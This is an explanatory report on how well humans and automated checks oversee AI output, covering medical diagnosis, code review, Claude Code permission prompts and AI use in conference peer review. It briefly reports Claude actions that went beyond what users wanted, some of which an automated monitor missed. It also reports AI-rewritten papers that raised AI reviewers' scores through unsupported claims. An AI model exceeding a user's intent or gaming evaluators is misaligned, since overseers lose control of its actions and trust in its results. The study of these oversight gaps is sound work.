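In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a case in which AI help went unused. They gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases and an hour to diagnose them. Half could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

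Some of these physicians may have seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it. Others may have asked poor questions and never seen it, since they had to operate the chatbot themselves. The physicians in Pakistan received prepared recommendations and had taken a course.

The American trial seems to show doctors trusting AI too little, and the Pakistani one shows them trusting it too much. The same doctor could do both. If she gives every recommendation moderate weight, she will lose some accuracy when the AI is wrong and gain less than she could when it is right. Telling her to be more sceptical would reduce the loss but also reduce the gain, so she needs some way to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

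Rejecting good advice becomes more costly as AI improves. A review reduces the number of errors only if:

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of correct items spoiled

With the first system in the illustrative example, the left side is 0.10 × 0.70, so reviewers could spoil up to 7.8% of the correct items before they added more errors than they corrected. With the better system, the left side is 0.01 × 0.28, and the limit falls to 0.28%, or about one correct item in 350. If the reviewers spoil one correct item in 100, they correct 14 errors and add about 50. The firm ends up with 86 wrong results, compared with 50 without reviewers.

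The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital may well accept fifty unnecessary follow-up scans to find fourteen missed cancers. But when both kinds of error are about equally bad, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time can easily make a 99% accurate system worse, unless he intervenes only when he has good reason to.

### When two are better than one

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people might achieve by overseeing AI. The least demanding is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is to detect individual errors and decide whether to overrule the system. The most demanding is *synergy*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either could alone.

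Synergy is a much higher standard than improvement, because people using an aid must outperform the aid alone as well as people without it. Skitka's aided students did better than the unaided ones, but that doesn't show that they did better than the aid alone. GPT-4 slightly raised the American physicians' median score, but the physicians using it still scored well below GPT-4 alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They tended to do worse on decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something were more promising. Combinations also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. This makes sense, because someone who knows the task better than the AI is usually better at telling when to overrule it. These findings are discouraging for human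 review, because reviewing means making decisions, and firms increasingly have people review systems that are more accurate than the reviewer.

An average over many experiments hides how differently people and AI worked together. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 on patient-care tasks found a modest improvement in physicians' performance. Other recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the process requires them to work through a case with it. If so, how the work is arranged matters as much as how good the model is.

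Combining people and AI can help because they miss different things. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Their reasons for revising were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out and trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI.

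A manager who sees only the revised rating can't tell these reasons apart. This is a problem for firms that judge human review by how often reviewers agree with the AI or change their minds. A 98% agreement rate could come from reviewers who carefully check an excellent system or from reviewers who click "confirm" without checking.

### A reviewer who has only the summary

Participants in the flight and diagnosis experiments had the information they needed to prove the AI wrong. Students could read the gauges, radiologists had the scan, and physicians had the full written case. The director in the depot example has only an AI system's answer and perhaps the summary it was based on, and neither includes the manager's doubt.

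However carefully she reads, she can find only the errors that show in the text, such as an impossible date or a claim that conflicts with something she already knows. Suppose half of the errors in such summaries are visible in this way, and she notices 70% of those when she reads with care. She can then catch at most 35% of all the errors, even if she checks every summary. She could raise that limit with access to the manager's notes, but not by working longer or concentrating harder.

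A reviewer without the source also has to judge by appearances. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that its answers were accurate. An AI summary is usually fluent whether or not it is accurate.

This affects how a firm should count its reviews. If "opened" means that someone opened the summary, the first factor may be 100% even though hardly anyone looks at the source documents. For errors that people can find only by checking the source documents, the firm should count how often people open those documents.

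The flight, radiology and diagnosis experiments left the original evidence in view, so none of them tested someone in the director's position. A direct test would give reviewers the same flawed summaries, let only half of them see the originals, and compare how many errors each group caught. It would also need to record how many of the reviewers with access opened the originals.

A trial in real clinics comes somewhat closer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians saw patients with the help of a chatbot's assessment and others without it. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell from the physicians' notes which group had written them, and it did little better than chance. They concluded that the physicians had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote. But these physicians could check a misleading assessment by questioning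 and examining the patient themselves, whereas the director would have to telephone the depot.

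## Software, where AI writes code faster than people can review it

Software teams were among the first to have AI both write and check their work, and the sites where they store code record who proposed each change, who commented on it and whether anyone later undid it. Researchers can therefore measure how human review changed as the amount of code grew. This is much harder in hiring, where outsiders can't see which applications a recruiter opened.

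### The path of a code change

In another invented case, the company that makes the haulage firm's route planner wants the planner to stop scheduling deliveries on bank holidays. A developer writes the new code in a separate copy of the program and runs tests, which check whether the code gives the expected answers. She then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add her change to the main version. A colleague reads it and asks whether she has allowed for Scotland, where some holidays are different. She hasn't, so she fixes the code. He approves it, and she *merges* the change into the main version. If the change causes trouble later, someone can *revert* (undo) it.

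AI systems now work at every step of a code change. A coding agent can write the change from a one-line request, run commands on the developer's computer, write the tests and open the pull request. An AI reviewer comments on the code, and the agent revises it. A person may then approve the result, but some companies accept certain changes after only an AI review.

The Scottish mistake could still go undetected despite all of this. If the agent assumes that England's holidays apply everywhere, it will probably write tests based on the same assumption, so the code will pass. An AI reviewer that compares the code with the agent's description will find a match. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. The colleague who knows about Scotland can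 still catch the mistake, but only if he reads the code.

People can also check an agent while it works by approving or refusing each command before it runs. This mainly guards against immediate damage, such as deleted files, whereas reviewing the pull request guards against faulty code.

### More code for each comment

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measures human review in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter of the study.

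Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter in early 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. The median rose by 202% among those whose work showed traces of AI and by 132% among the rest.

The table shows what happened to review. It leaves out accounts that submit in bulk, and the last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly figures.

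| Merged pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 370 | 600 | 770 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

People reviewed about the same share of pull requests with no detected AI use as before, but by June 2026 they wrote only 46% as many comments per line on them as in early 2024. For pull requests with detected AI use, the figure was 36%. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

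Most of the fall comes from longer pull requests. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each one, while the average length rose by 65% for those with no sign of AI and more than doubled for those with signs of it. Some of the extra length may need little attention, because the study also counted files that a program had generated or that developers had copied from elsewhere. If AI uses 1,000 lines for a feature that would otherwise take 500, a reviewer who writes two comments either way is commenting at half the rate per line, even if they are just as careful. But a longer change has more places for mistakes, and a reviewer who spends the same time on it will probably examine less of it.

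The figures roughly fit the idea that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention and are spreading it over more code. If output rose to 2.83 times its old level and the number of comments stayed the same, comments per line would fall to 35% of their old level, close to the 36% for AI-assisted code. However, the 2.83 is a median for regular contributors, while the 36% comes from a rate that pools everyone's pull requests. In the monthly figures, total human comments roughly doubled between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the number of lines in reviewed pull requests rose about 4.5 times. Total attention therefore grew, but many more projects and people were also active by 2026, so each reviewer may still have had no more attention to give.

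Accounts that submit in bulk get the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, under 30% from February 2026, and 20% by June. In projects active throughout the study, the share was higher, with a median of 40%, so some of the fall comes from newer projects. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI.

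It's also unclear whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently. Pull requests with detected AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors. Perhaps a few projects with few contributors merge a lot of AI-written code without review. The study also found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end, but some tools leave no trace, including the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex by default. Some of the code in the "no AI detected" group must therefore be AI-written, which could help explain why comments became rarer there as well.

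Review comments are also only an indirect measure of attention. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, or complain about a variable's name without following what the code does.

Review seems much rarer in some other open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined changes people made with AI, and found that 79.0% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues may have found more review because they chose prominent organisations, which are probably more likely to insist on it.

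### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a single company more closely. The company sells business software and doesn't limit how much its engineers use AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

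| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. AI probably caused only part of this, because developers chose when to start using it and other things at the company changed too. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.46. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

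The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without any comment roughly doubled. This is better evidence than the open-source figures that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention, because it follows the typical reviewer and not the total. Since reviewers had twice as much to read and wrote no more comments, many of the extra approvals probably involved little actual review, though some may have come from reviewers who read the code and found nothing wrong.

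Reviewers at this company don't seem to have been easier on AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. This suggests that reviewers were overloaded rather than too trusting of AI.

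*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports that reviewers engage with agents' work. Pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than people's. But all five agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. A likely reason is that developers often give agents simpler tasks, and the comparison of averages doesn't adjust for this.

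Careful review also became slower. Before the volume rose, nine in ten pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by giving a smaller share of its code this kind of review. Late in the study, it also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

### What a flat revert rate can show

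Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate also fell slightly, but He and colleagues consider it essentially flat. They checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored code soon after merging it. Within two weeks of such a merge, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by about the same amount. AI users seem to have been doing more work overall, without spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

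Reverts did not go up, which is some evidence that quality held. If human reviewers' comments had been preventing many serious faults, reverts should have risen when the share of pull requests with those comments fell by nearly half. Perhaps AI reviewers caught those faults, or human reviewers had been catching fewer than people assumed. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

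A revert requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it. The Scottish mistake might go unnoticed until 2 January, a bank holiday in Scotland but not in England. By then, other code might depend on the change, and the team would probably correct it in a new pull request, so the mistake would not appear in the revert rate. A two-week check would miss it too.

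Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. This doesn't show that code got worse, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for new faults or old ones. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog. The researchers also identified bug fixes mainly from titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, so some of the increase may come from clearer labelling.

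The growing number of pull requests also makes the revert rate look better. Suppose a developer used to open 100 pull requests in a given period, two of which were reverts, and now opens 180 in the same period. If her reverts rose 1.4 times, as He et al. estimate for reverts per developer, an average of 2.8 of those 180 would be reverts. Her revert rate would have fallen from 2% to 1.6%, although the company would have to undo 40% more changes.

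Code review also spreads knowledge of the program around the team. A reviewer who asks about Scottish holidays learns how the planner works and may be able to repair it later. If fewer people read the code, any resulting loss of knowledge may take years to appear in measures of quality. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release. That study predates coding agents, but it is a reason not to treat two weeks without reported problems after a merge as proof that the review was unnecessary.

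### Approving an agent's actions

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to keep the user in the loop by asking permission before every command and every file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The later figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is 97%.

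Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people approve without looking. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. They are evidently willing to disagree with it, at least when the request is infrequent and in plain language. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas few have a preference about how an agent lists files.

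Anthropic tested people's attention by paying 1,053 professional testers to complete a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which an AI model decides whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

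The AI check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of these, or about 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. The testers were therefore more likely to miss a command if the AI had missed it too, perhaps because some commands were less obviously dangerous than others. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the AI alone.

The participants were working in a test environment on a project that wasn't theirs, and they might well have paid more attention if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, so it had an interest in the result. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users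 had chosen which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not all be due to the check.

The automated check also does worse on subtler cases. In its earlier post, Anthropic reports testing it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, about nine. Anthropic says the check is clearly better for people who had switched off permission requests, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reading each request carefully.

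Few people seem to stay that careful for long. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Without an automated check, there may therefore often be no check at all, so the 13.6% matters less than it seems to.

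Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving each step, according to a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. That share rises to more than 40% by about 750 sessions, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to around 9%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users tend to step in when something seems unusual.

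Experienced users often move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting when needed. This could be a better use of their attention, because they no longer spend it on hundreds of harmless requests, but only if they interrupt at the right moments. We can't tell whether they do from the interruption rate. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which would require more interruptions even if they were watching no more closely than before.

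### Why AI laboratories let AI review code

The companies that build coding agents have gone furthest in using them. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as "roon" said that staff now have to use one AI to read what another has produced, although people still read the code a generation or so of models earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These three remarks don't show how common the experience is, and Bodkin and colleagues had reason to pick striking examples because they were arguing for *comprehension audits*, in which developers would have to explain their work to independent examiners.

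Anthropic's own measures suggest that it is moving in this direction. It reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a further stage in which Claude itself starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

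The main argument for automated review is that people can't keep up. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Agents also produce a lot besides code, such as plans and messages to one another. If a large group of agents exchanged 70,000 messages, one person would need about 194 hours to read them at ten seconds each.

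Anthropic also argues that automated checks are more consistent than people. The tests of Claude Code support this, since the AI blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Automated checks also have a commercial advantage, because agents that don't stop to ask permission can work for hours. Business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't, though they may already have been heavier users, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

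These results mostly concern blocking dangerous commands, a narrower job than reviewing code. A command that deletes a production database is dangerous whatever the user was trying to build. But a reviewer has to know what the program is for and where its users are to see that the route planner has the wrong holidays. The 89% from the permission experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many such mistakes an AI reviewer would catch.

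Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't treat AI review as a substitute for human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. This would probably be hard to follow, since in their data reviewers in open-source projects already have about 4.5 times as much code to read as in early 2024. Anthropic takes a middle position, making the automated check the default for many users but still recommending that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious harm. This would reserve their attention for the cases that matter most, if those cases can be identified in advance.

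## Peer review with AI on both sides

Software companies mostly encourage their staff to use AI and then look for ways to review the extra code. Scientific conferences have instead tried to restrict AI, because they want experts to judge papers themselves. Machine learning conferences are a hard test of such rules because their reviewers know the tools well, have a lot to read, and work unobserved.

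### From submission to decision

Machine learning researchers often value a paper at a leading conference as highly as a journal article. Authors submit a full paper, and several reviewers each comment on it and score it without knowing who wrote it. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an *area chair* weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to more senior organisers. Many reviewers are authors themselves. At ICML, authors must nominate a *reciprocal reviewer* for each paper they submit. This is a qualified author who reviews other people's papers in return.

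Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, about 17,300 people wrote 90,822 reviews for its main track, an average of more than five each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, nearly tripled its reviewing committee in a year, to over 28,000 people.

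People now use AI at every stage. Before the 2026 deadline, ICML gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers. Of 160 area chairs who answered a survey after the review process, 47% had used AI in that role, and nearly half of those who described how had used it to combine the reviews. An area chair may therefore read an AI summary of AI-polished reviews of an AI-assisted paper, although a person is responsible for each of these texts. (As for whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers, Sharma and colleagues traced most of the apparent effect to leniency towards weak papers.)

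### One conference, two rules

ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. In 2026, it kept the ban for some reviewers and gave others a permissive policy. Reviewers under the permissive policy could use AI to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest points or draft the review. Authors insisted on the ban for 29% of main-track papers.

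The organisers then ran an experiment on the papers whose authors had accepted either policy. They moved a random 10% of these (1,686 papers) to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

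Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. In a second experiment, the organisers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other and compared reviews of the same papers. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% longer, and scores were again almost identical. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher in the first experiment but not in the second. About half of the difference in the first experiment disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. Earlier research found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded.

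The experiment can't rule out a small effect on acceptance. With 1,686 papers under the ban, the true difference could be about two percentage points in either direction, which would be nearly 500 papers across the whole main track. Equal averages also don't show that the same papers got in. If AI led reviewers to overrate some papers and underrate others by the same amount, the averages would be much the same.

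### A rule that many reviewers ignored

The experiment compared two rules, and many reviewers ignored the one they were given, so these results do not show that AI makes no difference to reviews. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% used it, and 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. For example, 24% had asked it for feedback, questions or edge cases to raise, and 16% had used it to draft an outline or part of the review.

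Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Share of reviews classified as human-written | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| All main-track papers, by policy | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| Only papers that accepted either policy | 58.8% | 37.0% |
| Reviewers assigned at random | 48.2% | 35.4% |

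The second row matches the main experiment. If the detector is right, the ban reduced the share of reviews with AI in their text by only about 22 percentage points. If AI help raises a reviewer's score by 0.2 points, the average score would differ by only 0.04 points between the two policies (0.22 × 0.2), which the experiment could easily have missed. An effect of half a point would probably have shown up. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of changing a conference's rule, but weaker evidence about how AI affects a reviewer's judgement.

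The ban did influence reviewers. Of those who used no AI and explained why, 62% mentioned the policy. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. One admitted that AI may have led them to change their final judgement.

The limits are unclear partly because understanding a paper and judging it overlap. The permissive policy allows reviewers to use AI to help them understand a paper, but a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a proof may also learn that one step doesn't follow, which is a criticism. In the survey, 41% of reviewers under this policy had used AI to check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention.

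The survey probably understates how many broke the rules. Only about 7% of reviewers took part, winners of reviewing awards were overrepresented, and ICML excluded the people it had already caught.

### What a detector can't see

The detector classified about half of the reviews under the ban as at least partly AI-written, which suggests far more rule-breaking than the survey does. Some reviewers may have hidden their use of AI, but the detector also makes mistakes.

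In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on more than 50,000 reviews. They started with reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without AI, and had AI models polish them or write new ones. One detector, Pangram, identified 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and didn't flag any of the untouched human ones, though some of those may have been in its training data. But it classified 3.1% of the polished reviews as fully AI-generated.

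When a reviewer uses a model to polish a review, the result expresses the reviewer's opinions in the model's words. Detectors rely mainly on wording, so they can't show whether a criticism came from the reviewer or the model. The model may also add new points if the reviewer uploads the paper or doesn't tell it to preserve the review's content, and detectors then flag the review more often.

An error rate of 3% is serious for a conference that punishes people. NeurIPS, a conference of similar size to ICML, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their text with AI, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations.

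The same problem affects the best-known estimate of AI reviewing. Pangram labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Even if all the other reviewers had polished their text with AI, and Pangram had mislabelled 3.1% of those reviews, the true figure would still be about 19%. Reviews that AI expanded from a person's notes might require a larger correction. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews in which AI did only part of the work.

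### Punishing the reviewers it caught

ICML enforced its ban with a check that caught only some kinds of violation but was very unlikely to accuse anyone wrongly. It did not rely on general AI detectors, and a person verified each case. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

The check found 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews broke the ban. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

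The penalty also hurt people who had followed the rules. Co-authors lost their papers, and some area chairs had to find new reviewers. ICML probably missed most offenders. If 22.5% of the other reviewers under the ban also used AI, as the survey suggests, roughly 2,400 more people broke the rule, and ICML caught fewer than one in five offenders. The risk of losing a paper may still deter people, but an honest reviewer has reason to feel that the ban mostly burdens those who obey it.

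### The case against automated reviews

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not produce reviews at all. That would rule out AI reviews provided by conferences themselves, which they could otherwise offer if they can't stop reviewers from using AI. The paper finds that current systems fail two minimum conditions: AI reviewers must preserve the variety of opinion that a conference gets from several experts, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science.

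The researchers generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the texts were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Two AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews. The higher similarity may not be a fault, since two good reviewers who spot the same mistake will write similar things. But the AI reviewers also asked stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common human phrases appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

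To test the second condition, Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each paper using an AI review as a guide. This cost about $0.25 a paper and involved no new experiments. AI reviewers then scored the papers an average of 0.45 points higher out of ten. Many of the changes were to style, such as extra hedges and emphasis, but the model also invented interpretations that the results didn't support. Only AI reviewers scored the new versions, so the test doesn't show whether human reviewers would have been fooled too. The researchers reply that a paper that fools one person won't necessarily fool the next. Human errors partly cancel out when a conference combines reviews, but AI reviewers share their errors, and the same rewriting raised scores from both GPT and Claude.

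Human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time, against 71% for the AI scores. Area chairs may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written, which would widen the gap.

A purpose-built system has done better. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports 82% on 300 ICLR papers for the system's scores, which no area chair had seen. Georgantas's contact address is at the product being tested, and the sample contained an unusually large share of outstanding papers, which are easier to tell from rejected ones. Still, a recent model given a one-paragraph prompt reached 80% on a subset of these papers, so the earlier finding that GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 may no longer describe the best models.

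Human reviewing also sets a low standard. In trials at NeurIPS, a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In another experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find certain planted flaws. This shows that a human signature on a review doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the details, though it doesn't establish how often reviewers miss flaws in general.

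### An official AI reviewer

In a trial in late 2025, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check the mathematics, searched for related work, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each.

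In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more nitpicking. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

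Taking part was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews AI had written. The developers ran the evaluation themselves, and OpenAI donated the computing credits. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues had a model insert 783 errors into published papers. The system found 64% of them, while a single request to the same kind of model found 43%. Another model judged whether each error had been found, and errors that people make may be harder to spot than inserted ones.

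The reviewers' answers suggest that people and AI notice different things. About 47% said the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. An additional AI review is useful if the human reviewers keep working as hard as before. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper, so it doesn't seem to have replaced their judgement, though it may not have improved many decisions either.

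The AI review could affect the decision even though it didn't include a score. Senior committee members could use it when choosing which papers to reject in the first round, and authors could reply only if their papers reached the second. An AI review that misread a table could therefore count against a paper before its authors could point out the mistake.

### Asking for the reviewer's own words

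Other conferences are trying to separate a reviewer's own opinion from any later AI help. ICLR (2025) let reviewers use AI for its 2026 conference if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. A newer version, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, also requires anyone who uses AI on a review to submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the AI. Senior organisers can compare these with the final review, and may reject the reviewer's own papers if the final review differs substantially from them.

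This is a better rule than a ban on judging with AI, because it gives organisers something to check. It also encourages people to form an opinion before they see the AI's, which should reduce anchoring. But a reviewer can have a chatbot write the "original" too, which the policy forbids but is hard to detect. Busy organisers also have to find time for the comparison.

In 2026, NeurIPS is running a different experiment, in which volunteers review papers with no AI, open-ended AI help or structured AI help. The conference provides the AI tool and records what reviewers ask it. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing what AI help, if any, each reviewer had. This should reveal much more about the effects of AI than ICML's experiment could, provided volunteers use no other AI.

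When ICML asked in a survey how conferences could help, respondents most often suggested giving each reviewer fewer papers. To cut the average from 5.2 reviews to four, ICML would have needed about 5,400 more reviewers or 5,700 fewer submissions.

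## When a person signs but does not review: insurance, public decisions and the law

Scientific conferences can decide how much of a review a person has to do. Health insurers and public bodies have less freedom, because the law often requires a person to take part in their decisions. An organisation can technically comply by keeping a person in the process but removing most of their work. Two lawsuits accuse large American health insurers of doing this. Both concern software older than today's chatbots, and neither has reached trial.

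### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 using a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours.

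Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. Its PxDx software compares the codes on a claim with the list and flags any mismatch. A medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, then signs the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 at a time in about ten seconds. Another director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed of about 1.2 seconds per claim.

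Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

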